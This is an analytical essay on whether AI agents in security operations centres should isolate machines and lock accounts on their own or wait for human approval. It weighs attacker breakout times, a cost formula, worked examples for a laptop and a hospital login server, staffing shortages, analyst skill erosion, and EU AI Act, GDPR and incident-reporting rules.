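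But attackers who start stealing data quickly don't always finish quickly. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike timed at an American law firm, the attacker persuaded an employee to grant remote access and began copying files to Google Drive four minutes later. The copying continued until nearly an hour and a half after the break-in. If the files left at a steady rate, cutting the connection after 30 minutes would have prevented about two-thirds of the copying.

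Other intruders move slowly. According to *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), some state-backed operations persist for months. When a SOC notices one of these, waiting another hour for approval does little further harm. But the analyst often can't tell whether an intruder is fast or slow. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley, who wrote the SANS survey on AI, described an intrusion that went from reconnaissance to other machines within minutes, using scripts that the responders suspected AI had written. Bromiley argued that "detection thresholds and on-call rotations assume some attacker dwell", and that this slack is disappearing.

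### Where the time goes

Kohgadai reports that in the ViB survey, an alert waits an average of 55 minutes (median 23) before an analyst picks it up, and the investigation then takes an average of 75 minutes (median 45). On average, more than two hours pass between the alert and the end of the investigation, though a minority of very slow SOCs or alerts pull up the averages.

Nearly all of that time goes to queueing and investigating rather than approval, and an agent can start investigating at once and finish in minutes. The table shows the remaining delay under different arrangements, assuming that the alert fires as soon as the intruder gets in, the agent takes two and a half minutes (the median for *CORTEX*), and breakout times follow the curve above with an average of 29 minutes.

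| Arrangement | Minutes until containment | Intruders who have spread by then |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, average SOC | 130 | 99% |
| No agent, median waits | 68 | 90% |
| Agent investigates, its request waits 23 minutes like any other alert, and an analyst checks it for 12 | 38 | 73% |
| Agent investigates and an analyst on watch answers in 10 minutes | 12.5 | 35% |
| Agent acts alone | 2.5 | 8% |

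Most of the harm in the 38-minute case comes from requests waiting in the queue. A SOC that installs an agent but sends its requests to the same inbox as everything else has sped up only the easiest part of the process. If someone watches for requests, the share of intruders who spread falls by half while a person still approves the agent's decisions.

These figures are rough. The survey covers alerts of every kind, and analysts presumably pick up a ransomware alert faster than a suspicious advertisement. Agents may also save less time than the table assumes. The survey's AI users reported cutting investigation time by about a third on average, which would reduce 75 minutes to 50.

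What the second premise needs is a measured approval latency. According to *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), human decisions and approval workflows typically take up most of the total response time. That is plausible, but the published timings nearly all mix approval with other work:

| Source | With people | Automated | What the clock covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliaQuest, 2025 | 16 hours | 4 minutes | Containment |
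| Expel, second quarter of 2022 | 2 hours (median) | 15 minutes (median) | Completing a remediation action |
| Expel, 2026 | Not given | 14 minutes (mean) | Remediation of high and critical incidents |
| Sophos, year to May 2026 | Not given | 89 seconds | From opening a case to an automated response |

ReliaQuest calls the 16 hours the maximum time for manual work in one sentence and the average in another. Either way, it compares automation with no automation. It leaves out SOCs where an agent has already investigated and prepared the action and needs only a person's click to approve it.

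The figures from Expel, a managed detection provider, have the same problem. Expel's *Automated remediation* gives the two-hour median for actions people carried out by hand, which may include finding someone with the right access and waiting for them to finish something else. Expel's *What is auto remediation?* shows that automation isn't instant either. If the 14 minutes start at the break-in, then by the curve 38% of intruders have spread before the software finishes.

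Sophos (2026) measures its 89 seconds only on cases that its AI has authority to resolve. The AI closes 52% of all cases without a person, while analysts decide on the high-stakes ones before action is taken. Because the AI gets the well-understood cases, the 89 seconds doesn't show how much time it would save on hard ones.

One incident comes closer to showing how long approval takes. *How Darktrace Could Have Stopped a Surprise DDoS Incident* (Sosa, 2022) describes a Darktrace customer that had set the software to require approval before acting. At 06:36 one August morning, the software requested approval to block an infected device's outgoing connections. At 06:59, malware that recruits machines to flood websites arrived on the device. The customer didn't quarantine the device until 08:54, 2 hours and 18 minutes after the request, probably because nobody had been online.

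Sosa, who works at Darktrace, concludes that the software should have acted alone. The timeline supports faster human approval equally well, because approval within 23 minutes would also have kept the malware off the device. The intruder had been inside since midnight, so the customer lost more time before the request than after it.

The proposed block would also have lasted only an hour. Sosa argues that this would have given staff time to get online, but the block would have expired at 07:36, more than an hour before they acted. The software might have renewed it after further suspicious activity, but without a renewal, automatic containment with a time limit only helps if someone responds before it expires.

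### When waiting costs more than it saves

The third premise compares two costs, and a SOC can work out which is larger for a given action. Let

- p be the probability that the attack is real,
- L the loss if it spreads,
- F(d) the share of real attacks that spread during the delay d,
- C the cost of a wrong containment, and
- r the share of wrong containments that reviewers stop.

If the agent acts at once, the company pays C whenever the agent is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p)·C. If the agent asks first, some real attacks spread during the wait, and reviewers still let some wrong containments through. The expected cost is then p·L·F(d) + (1 − p)·C·(1 − r). Acting at once is cheaper when

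p·L·F(d) > (1 − p)·C·r.

The left side is the harm caused by the delay, and the right side is the harm the reviewers prevent. If reviewers approve everything, r is zero, so the right side is zero and any delay is a waste. A SOC that keeps an approval step therefore has to believe that its reviewers stop a decent share of mistakes.

Reviewers also refuse some correct requests. Let q be the share of correct containments they refuse, and suppose that an attack they leave alone eventually spreads. A refusal then adds a loss only if the attack hadn't already spread during the wait, so acting at once is better when

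p·L·[F(d) + q·(1 − F(d))] > (1 − p)·C·r.

In Bono's phishing trial, r was 0.46 and q was 0.12 for "malicious" verdicts. These figures give a rough idea of both rates, but the rates for containment could be quite different.

The rule leaves out the reviewers' pay. It also assumes that the intruder is still on the first machine when the agent makes its request. If half of the intruders have already moved on by then, the delay can do harm only in the other half of cases, which halves the rule's left side. Late detection therefore weakens the case for skipping approval, because the fast attackers have already moved on from the machine the agent would isolate.

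### A laptop and a hospital's login server

Suppose an agent is right on half of its requests, so p is 0.5, and reviewers take ten minutes and perform as they did in the trial. The curve gives F(10) as 0.29, and the refusals raise the bracketed term on the left to 0.38.

The agent first wants to isolate a salesperson's laptop. Needless isolation costs the company $500 in lost work, and an attack that spreads costs it $200,000. These amounts are invented, but the comparison is so lopsided that it hardly matters:

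- Asking first costs 0.5 × $200,000 × 0.38, or about $38,000 per request.
- The reviewers save 0.5 × $500 × 0.46, or $115.

The agent should isolate the laptop without asking. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $250 per request. With a careful reviewer who answers in five minutes, acting at once is still better whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 1.3%. Near that threshold, the SOC would isolate more than 70 uninfected laptops for each infected one. That is worthwhile according to the formula, but employees probably wouldn't accept it, and the SOC would soon have to stop.

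The agent next asks to isolate the server that checks every sign-in at a hospital. If the agent is wrong, doctors can't open patient records until somebody reconnects the server. Suppose that outage would cost $2 million and an attack spreading from the server would cost $5 million. The agent is again right half the time, which is plausible because administrators' ordinary work on such a server, like resetting passwords in bulk, looks a lot like an intruder's.

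| Reviewers | r | q | Cost of asking, per request | Saving from review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the phishing trial, answering in 10 minutes | 0.46 | 0.12 | $0.94 million | $0.46 million | Act at once |
| Careful and on watch, answering in 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.02 | $0.44 million | $0.90 million | Ask |
| Equally careful but on call, answering in an hour | 0.90 | 0.02 | $2.19 million | $0.90 million | Act at once |

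So even for the hospital, an approval step is worth having only if the reviewer is both good and quick. For the careful reviewer, the two choices break even at about 12 minutes, but the three record checks in the earlier backup example took 12 to 40 minutes. A reviewer can answer in five minutes by skipping the checks, but that lowers r, which is the reason to ask for approval.

The result also depends heavily on p. With the careful five-minute reviewer, acting at once is better if the agent is right more than about two-thirds of the time. Microsoft reports 99% precision for attack disruption, and at that level, under the rule, isolating the server immediately is better. But the hospital needs to know the precision for login servers, and it may have only two of them. The hospital would need years of false alarms to estimate that figure from its own records.

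The money amounts also hide disagreement about how to compare lost revenue with other harms. At a hospital, for example, a wrong containment might delay surgery, and so might ransomware. People should argue about this comparison before an attack. The formula is useful mainly because people using it have to say which number they disagree about.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

In most cases, the best reply to the speed argument is to authorise the agent in advance to take small, reversible actions and have a person decide on the large ones. Vallabhaneni and colleagues build this division into their design, and Expel sells a service that uses it. Expel's customers can pre-approve the isolation of computers and the suspension of accounts but exclude production systems, critical infrastructure or particular people. A customer could let Expel isolate the salesperson's laptop but not the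 login server.

An agent that needs approval to isolate the server should still be able to take a smaller action while it waits. If the alert points to one administrator's account, the agent could suspend that account and leave the server running. A mistake might then cost $5,000 instead of $2 million, so under the rule, acting at once is better than waiting for any of the reviewers above, even if the smaller action stops only half of the attacks. The agent can meanwhile ask a person about isolating the server, and that person has more time to decide because the attack's most likely route is closed.

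Someone needs to take over before a temporary block expires. In January 2026, Darktrace detected ransomware at a healthcare organisation where its software could act without human approval. The software blocked suspicious connections, which gave the customer time to respond, but the attack continued when the blocks expired. Darktrace attributes such failures to time limits running out or to people responding too slowly. Longer blocks would help against attackers but would also prolong the disruption from each mistake, so their length should depend on how soon a person can look at the case. For example, if nobody starts work before 09:00, a one-hour block that begins at 06:36 will expire before anyone can review it.

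The other obvious remedy is to have approvers on duty around the clock. This reduces d without removing the person, and in the 2022 Darktrace case a night-shift analyst could have done everything the automatic block would have done. A hired provider can supply such an analyst, but whoever answers at 03:00 may not know that the hospital is moving its accounts to a new system that night, in which case approval gets faster but r stays low. Sophos staff phone the customer's contacts before acting alone, which partly solves this problem if the calls take a few minutes rather than an hour. Round-the-clock approval also depends on having enough analysts to staff the shifts.

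### The damage from acting fast and wrongly

Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* disagreed about how much harm a wrong containment does. One view was that a wrongly locked account is "not a big deal", and another was that automated actions are too risky. Both can be right, since the first may refer to a salesperson's account and the second to a hospital's server.

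*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared human review with automatic containment in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Human review contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks, and about 2 of its 16 actions a day were false positives.

The faster method therefore contained about half as many attacks. If every containment took the median time and breakouts followed the curve above, human review would have stopped about 12 attacks before they spread, and automatic containment 12 or 13. This is a crude calculation about a simulation, and it depends on how Canale modelled the analysts. But it shows why a vendor's containment time is hard to interpret without the number of attacks contained, since an agent can look very fast by acting only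 on easy cases. A SOC can also use both methods and let people handle the cases the software doesn't contain.

Wrong containments can do more harm when they happen together, which the formula leaves out because it multiplies the harm of one mistake by the number of mistakes. Suppose the company in the backup example moves 40 servers to the new storage provider on the same night. An agent that mistakes one backup for data theft will probably make the same mistake 40 times within an hour, and the company will lose its whole file system instead of one server. An analyst would very likely get suspicious by the third identical request. A SOC can easily get much of this protection by letting the agent isolate two or three servers an hour on its own and requiring approval for any more, although the response to a real attack on 40 servers would then have to wait for a person too.

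An attacker could also exploit automatic containment. Someone who knows that a burst of strange sign-in attempts gets an account suspended could use such bursts to suspend every doctor's account in the hospital without knowing any passwords.

In *Where Should Humans Sit in AI-Driven Cybersecurity?*, Whitelaw (2026), a strategist at Exabeam, accepts that approving every action adds delay where speed matters. Whitelaw prefers agents that act within set limits while people watch and step in, and sees unobserved decisions as the main danger. This seems right for laptops, but stepping in afterwards is a poor substitute for approval on the login server, because every sign-in fails from the moment the agent acts, and the analyst may have trouble signing in to reverse the mistake.

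## The argument that there are too few analysts to approve

Approval is fast only if someone is on duty to answer, and many SOCs say they don't have enough people. The shortage argument is that more alerts arrive than analysts can look at and companies can't hire enough analysts to catch up, so software has to make the decisions.

Buyers and advisers make this argument as well as vendors. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, CISOs said that billions of alerts a day make automation essential. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told a conference that staff will probably never keep up with the pace at which companies build agents. His answer, Cybersecurity Dive reported, was to "use agents to monitor agents". In the Omdia survey for Rapid7, 95% of respondents said AI was helping with staff shortages.

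Kohgadai reports that the average organisation in the ViB survey leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. Of the respondents, 60% said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter, and 40% said they had switched off, or might switch off, a detection rule because they couldn't investigate its alerts. An alert that nobody opens gets no human judgement, so having an agent investigate it is almost certainly an improvement. But the usual calculation doesn't show whether the agent should also act on its verdict without human approval.

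### Ninety-four analysts

That calculation comes from SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper by Mathias Fuchs. TandemTrace, whose AI platform serves as the paper's example, sponsored it. A mid-sized organisation that gets 4,500 alerts a day, Fuchs argues, would need nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks to give each alert ten minutes. The arithmetic is right:

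4,500 × 10 minutes = 750 hours = 93.75 eight-hour shifts.

Ninety-four is a little low as a staffing figure. Alerts arrive seven days a week and most people work five, so filling 94 shifts a day takes about 131 people, not counting cover for holidays and lunch breaks.

The weak input is the 4,500. According to Kohgadai, the median organisation gets roughly 100 alerts a day, and a few very large ones pull the average up to nearly 1,000. The "mid-sized" organisation in the SANS paper therefore gets 45 times as many alerts as the median one in the ViB survey. The two may be counting different things, since a SOC that counts alerts after its software has filtered and merged them will report far fewer. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

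| What people do | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 4,500 alerts for 10 minutes each | 750 | 94 | People can't triage everything |
| Read 100 alerts for 10 minutes each | 17 | 2 | People can review every verdict |
| Fully investigate 100 alerts for 45 minutes each | 75 | 9 | An agent should investigate, at least in smaller SOCs |
| Read 4,500 alerts in groups of five, 10 minutes a group | 150 | 19 | Grouping helps, but most SOCs still can't read everything |
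| Approve containment for 4,500 alerts, with an agent that makes 55 requests | 11–37 | 1–5 | Keep approval |
| Approve containment for 4,500 alerts, with an agent that makes 1,200 requests | 240–800 | 30–100 | Fix the agent first |

The groups of five are an invented example, and a group may well take longer to read than a single alert. But grouping can greatly reduce the number of analysts needed. The compromised database server at the supercomputing centre set off about 1,100 alerts. If they had all arrived on one day, 23 analysts would have been needed to read them under the ten-minute rule, although they all concerned the same break-in.

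The two approval rows assume that every "malicious" verdict leads to a containment request and a proper check takes 12 to 40 minutes, as in the backup example. The figure of 55 requests is based on Tsegai and colleagues' improved design, which wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. The figure of 1,200 is based on Amazon's agent, which misjudged about 27% of the unusually deceptive false alarms in its test, so it is probably too high for an ordinary queue. Even so, the number of approvers a SOC needs depends at least as much on how many false alarms its agent raises as on how many alerts it receives.

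Fuchs recommends that AI investigate while analysts keep authority over decisions, and doesn't use the figure of 94 analysts to argue against approval. Fuchs also accepts that an entirely human SOC may still suit very small organisations.

At the median organisation, reviewing every verdict looks feasible. Banstola and colleagues timed the university analysts from loading a ticket into the agent to closing it, including any interruptions. The three regular users had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. At those speeds, 100 tickets a day would occupy two to four analysts. That is far fewer than 94, but still a lot for the 18% of SOCs in the ViB survey with fewer than five full-time analysts.

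Small SOCs can make a stronger shortage argument, based on the hours they have to cover. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, and about five once holidays are included. With an accurate agent, a SOC that gets 100 alerts a day might get one or two containment requests, so it would need five people to cover perhaps an hour of approvals a day. Hiring them wouldn't be sensible, but the SOC can share the cost with other companies by using a provider. Crowley lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that SOCs most often outsource. Fifty such customers, each sending one request a day, would generate 10 to 33 hours of checking a day, which a few analysts could handle.

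### What the shortage figures count

The SANS paper also cites a worldwide shortage of 4.8 million security workers, a figure from ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024). ISC2, a professional association that certifies security workers, put the active workforce at 5.5 million and the number needed at 10.2 million.

ISC2 calculated the gap by asking people in the field how many professionals their organisations required to be properly secure, then subtracting the number already working. The number needed is therefore an estimate of what respondents would like, and an organisation can contribute to the gap without having advertised a job or budgeted for one. The estimate also covers the whole profession, so it can't show how many SOC analysts are missing.

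ISC2 has since stopped publishing the shortage figure. The association explains in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people, that respondents now rank missing skills above missing staff. The SANS paper repeated the old figure the following March. In SANS's own workforce survey of almost 1,000 people, skills gaps also overtook headcount as the main concern (SANS, 2026).

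A SOC can be short of analysts even when qualified people are available. When ISC2 asked respondents what caused their skills shortages, 30% said they couldn't find people with the right skills, 29% lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 23% had trouble keeping them. Over the previous year, 39% had seen a hiring freeze in their security teams and 24% had seen layoffs. About a third said they had the right number of staff.

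Job advertisements also suggest that a lack of money is a large part of the problem. The recruitment firm CyberSN counted 235,786 American security job postings from January to September 2026, the fewest for those months in four years (*Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September*, 2026). That was 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025, when postings were unusually high, but only about 4% fewer than in 2024. The number of postings isn't the number of jobs, and some employers may be advertising less because they have bought AI. Still, if employers had money for millions of analysts they couldn't find, they would presumably be advertising more.

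A SOC has to manage without more analysts if trained people don't exist, but if the company has frozen hiring, "we have too few analysts to approve" means that it has decided not to pay for approval. That may be a reasonable decision, but the company should make it openly and compare the salaries with the cost of the mistakes that reviewers would catch. Crowley's survey of security leaders suggests how a company can make this decision unintentionally. The leaders named people as the main limit on funding their priorities, citing headcount caps, hiring freezes and competition for experienced staff, and Crowley observes that technology budgets move faster than headcount approvals. A SOC manager may therefore get an agent well before getting someone to check its decisions.

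In the same survey, practitioners named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge more often than any other problem, but only 14% did so.

32% of practitioners said that management pays close attention to hiring and retention, compared with 59% of leaders. Only 69 leaders responded, but the 27-point gap is too large to attribute to chance (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 15 to 39 points). Even among leaders, 36% said that management either doesn't understand the urgency of keeping staff or doesn't engage with the SOC's staffing at all.

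Asked what works best for keeping SOC staff, 26% of respondents said meaningful work, 24% career progression, 16% training and 14% money. A job that consists of approving an agent's requests offers little meaningful work, and most of the analysts Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed did not much want to share tasks with automation in this way. A badly designed approval step could therefore drive out the analysts it depends on, while an agent that takes over dull work might keep them. One of the university analysts told Banstola and colleagues that, with the agent, less time went on "boring procedural tasks" and more on analysis.

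### Who learns to judge the agent

Analysts also learn by working dull tickets. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of SOC training, describes how entry-level analysts learn on the job what their education left out. They follow playbooks closely at first and rely on them less as they gain experience. The study also notes that analysts can lose their skill with a tool after they stop using it. If an agent takes the junior work, a SOC may save money on junior analysts now but have nobody senior enough to overrule the agent in five years.

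Some practitioners in the Thurner interviews said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought models help junior staff most. If both are right, the staff who benefit most from a model are the least able to tell when it is wrong. One engineer was glad that juniors now put their questions to the SOC's AI search tool, which frees senior staff for more important work. But senior analysts who no longer hear those questions have fewer chances to notice what juniors have misunderstood.

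The university SOC shows how quickly the supply of reviewers could run out. The researchers sensibly offered the agent only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, all of whom had worked there for at least six months and had learned to investigate by hand. Most of the SOC's analysts are students who stay for one to two years. In the last two weeks of the study, one regular user said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." If new recruits start out that way, within about two years the SOC may have no analysts left who learned to investigate without it.

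The worry is much older than language models. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which observed that the people then monitoring automated systems were former manual operators, and that later generations couldn't be expected to have those skills.

Gartner analyst Pete Shoard predicts in The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025) that 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030. Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* reports another Gartner forecast, that a third of senior SOC roles will stay empty for more than a year because fewer juniors get the experience to fill them. The mechanism is plausible, but the 75% figure is weak evidence because neither article explains how Gartner reached its figure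 or what would count as erosion.

To measure the loss, a SOC would have to test its analysts before deploying the agent and test the same analysts without it a year or two later. Comparing juniors with seniors is a poor substitute, because senior analysts are not always more skilled. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught more malicious emails than their more experienced colleagues. An hour of sorting email is weak evidence about performance in complex investigations, but the result is a reason to test reviewers rather than assume that the senior ones are better.

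AI might also help to train the replacements. A CISO in the Thurner interviews had deployed a tool that writes training material and tests for new analysts, mainly for an office with high turnover, and said that onboarding had become much faster. Faster onboarding doesn't necessarily teach analysts to disagree with a model, though. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes choosing tasks for juniors partly for what they will learn, and having the agent withdraw its help as they improve. Gartner recommends regular manual verification as part of training. Both approaches take analysts' time, but not necessarily much. A junior who investigates five alerts a week by hand, at 45 minutes each, spends about a tenth of the working week on them.

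### Where the freed time goes

Most SOCs don't expect to shrink. In the ViB survey, 57% expect AI to change roles but not headcount, and 9% expect headcount to grow. Up to 34% may therefore expect cuts, and finance departments may impose cuts on some of the others. Shoard told the conference that companies hoping to lay off SOC staff after buying AI would be disappointed.

If a SOC keeps its staff, an agent could leave them more time for review. Suppose a SOC gets 100 alerts a day and investigates 78 of them, at 45 minutes each. AI users in the survey cut investigation time by about a third on average, which would save this SOC 19.5 hours a day. Investigating the other 22 alerts, at the new speed of 30 minutes each, would take 11 of those hours. The remaining 8.5 hours would be enough for 13 to 42 proper checks of containment requests. If an accurate agent made one or two requests a day,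 the staff could check them all and have most of that time left.

Managers may not use the freed time to review the agent. Kohgadai suggests that analysts use it for threat hunting (searching for intruders that no alert has flagged), detection engineering and incident response. Review isn't on the list, although 41% of respondents in the Omdia survey worry about over-reliance. Hunting provides some check on automatic closure, because a hunter may find an attack that the agent dismissed. In the ViB survey, 38% said that a hunt had uncovered malicious activity their detection tools had missed.

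For a SOC with 4,500 alerts a day, the shortage of analysts is a good reason to stop reviewing every "benign" verdict. People can't read all of the more than 4,000 alerts closed as benign each day, but they can fully investigate a random 1% of them in about 33 hours of work, or roughly four shifts.

A shortage of analysts is a much weaker reason to stop requiring approval for containment, because a SOC can also reduce the number of approvals it needs. When attacks are rare, most requests in a long containment queue are false alarms, so the SOC with the most requests usually has the agent least suited to acting without approval. A large attack that hits hundreds of computers at once is an exception, but one person can approve a single decision for all of them. On an ordinary day, replacing the agent that makes 1,200 requests with the one that makes 55 would remove about 95% of the approval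 work and more than 1,100 potential lockouts. Letting the original agent act without approval would remove all of the work, but the agent would then carry out those lockouts.

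## What law, auditors and insurers require of human sign-off

The law probably doesn't require human approval for what most SOC agents do, though a SOC may keep an approval step because it believes otherwise, even where speed and staffing favour letting the agent act alone. The EU's AI Act seems to leave most SOC agents outside its strictest rules. Incident-reporting laws set deadlines for telling the authorities but don't regulate who may isolate a computer, and government guidance only recommends approval for high-impact actions. Data-protection law provides the clearest legal reason to involve a person, but only for some account lockouts.

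### Is a SOC agent "high-risk"?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. A SOC agent's likeliest way into that class is the entry for critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The system is a "safety component".
- It helps to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
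- A government has designated the organisation using it as a critical entity.

The hospital in our earlier example doesn't meet the second condition, because health care isn't on the list. Yet wrongly isolating its login server could delay surgery, so the entry is a poor guide to where a mistake would do the most harm.

Most SOC agents also fail the first condition. Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) lists a decoy system that identifies and neutralises threats in real time as one example, so the exclusion covers software that acts on threats as well as software that only raises alerts. An agent sold purely to detect and contain attacks is probably outside this entry, whether or not anyone approves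 its actions.

The word "solely" leaves some doubt. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, excludes security monitoring for energy grids from the high-risk category, but the system it describes alerts staff and runs independently of the equipment controlling the grid. An agent that could isolate a computer controlling a substation does not fit that description. The page also gives two examples of anomaly detectors for electricity grids that could describe the same product. It treats one as high-risk because it supports decisions about matters such as grid stability, and the other as not high-risk because a human operator checks the anomalies.

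The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. It ties a "safety function" to the vendor's intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property. But the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A lawyer could argue that this covers an agent that could black out a town by isolating the wrong machine. Recital 55 is a good counterargument for a product that only does security, though no court seems likely to settle the point soon.

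A vendor's marketing can also affect the classification. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that a product's intended purpose includes what its sales materials promote. A contract clause ruling out high-risk uses doesn't help if the advertising encourages them. Systems that monitor workers' performance are high-risk under a separate entry, so an agent sold to catch intruders could become high-risk if its vendor also sold it to rate how carefully employees behave.

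Adding an approval step would not be enough to change such a product's high-risk classification, according to ADVANT Nctm. The Act exempts some "preparatory" tasks, but the European Commission considers a system that recommends a particular outcome too influential to qualify. An agent that only proposes disabling an account would therefore be treated much like one that disables it. The exemption is also unavailable to systems that profile people. Profiling can include evaluating people's behaviour, location or movements, and an impossible-travel check comes close to doing that.

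All of this is provisional, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) are not legally binding and the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The July regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and moved the start date for the critical-infrastructure and employment entries from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

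Systems already in use may be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030. McCann FitzGerald puts the cut-off for this exemption at 2 December 2027 and ADVANT Nctm at 2 August 2026, but both wrote before the final text. Vendors routinely replace an agent's underlying model, which could end the exemption if it counts as a significant change.

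One duty in the Act does apply to companies that run ordinary SOC agents, because it covers every company that supplies or uses AI at work. Until July, these companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A SOC could probably comply by training its analysts, without requiring them to approve the agents' decisions.

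### What Article 14 means by oversight

Article 14, the Act's rule on human oversight, may still affect SOCs through contracts. The Commission points out that customers may choose, for security or liability reasons, to buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements, even if the law doesn't oblige them to.

This article requires vendors to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, particularly when the system gives people recommendations, as most SOC agents do.

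Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require approval before a system acts. An agent that disables accounts by itself could comply if somebody can monitor it, reverse its lockouts and switch it off. The only exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. This rule has its own exceptions for police and border control.

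Making reviewers aware of over-reliance is also a weak safeguard. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts knew how often the agent's verdicts were right but still missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared. A company could meet this part of Article 14 with a training session and an on-screen warning and still have reviewers who catch few mistakes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act might help a SOC more, because it requires vendors of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Blackpoint's customers, for example, have no such figure for wrongful lockouts. If SOC agents stay outside the high-risk class, customers will have to negotiate for accuracy figures.

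### When a lockout is an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more demanding in one respect. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The GDPR's recitals mention the security of a service as one purpose for which a law might authorise such decisions.

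A 20-minute lockout of a salaried employee is unlikely to be significant enough, because the employee loses only some work and gets the account back. A freelancer who loses a week's income because an agent suspended an account has a much better case, and so does a bank customer who can't pay the rent. The duration and consequences of a lockout therefore matter more than the kind of action, and a SOC can keep many lockouts below the threshold by having someone review them quickly.

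Courts have looked at whether the human involvement was real. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivations of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud as automated decisions, because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An agent's recommendation to disable an account might count as an automated decision for the same reason if analysts nearly always follow it.

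European data-protection regulators expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. If an analyst clicks "approve" without looking, the decision may satisfy the company's own policy but still count as fully automated in law, and the company can lose the legal benefit of having a human reviewer.

### Reporting deadlines

Two EU laws set deadlines for many security operations centres (SOCs). NIS2 covers essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy and health, and DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers financial firms. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates listed companies. CIRCIA, a 2022 law, covers critical infrastructure, but its duties depend on implementing rules.

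| Rule, as adopted | What starts the clock | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| DORA | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| SEC rule | Deciding that an incident is material to investors | 4 business days |
| CIRCIA | Reasonably believing that a covered incident has happened | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom |

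These deadlines are for reporting an attack, not for stopping it. A ten-minute approval takes up about 4% of DORA's four-hour limit and less than 1% of NIS2's 24-hour limit. DORA also requires firms to activate their containment plans "without delay", but a plan can include a person who approves the action. These laws therefore give vendors only a weak argument for removing approval.

The laws indirectly favour speed. If a SOC isolates one laptop before the intruder spreads, the incident may never become serious enough to report. But needless containment can also create an incident. Under NIS2, an event that compromises the availability of a service can be reportable if it causes severe disruption, which could happen if an agent cuts off a hospital's login server by mistake.

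It is less clear when a company becomes "aware" of an incident that only its agent has noticed. Suppose an agent returns the verdict "malicious" at 01:00, and its request for approval waits until an analyst arrives at 08:00. The company would say that it became aware at 08:00. A regulator might reply that the company had chosen to let software investigate for it, so its 24 hours to report began at 01:00 and seven of them had already passed. The log records the time of the verdict, so the company would have trouble hiding the gap.

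NIS2 and DORA make management responsible for security, but neither requires an analyst to approve each lockout. NIS2 requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its cybersecurity measures, and allows countries to hold managers liable for failures. DORA gives a firm's management ultimate responsibility for its technology risks. Standing authorisation fits these duties best, because somebody senior can approve the policy.

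### What governments recommend

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out giving an agent the power to isolate a hospital's login server, even if a person approves every request.

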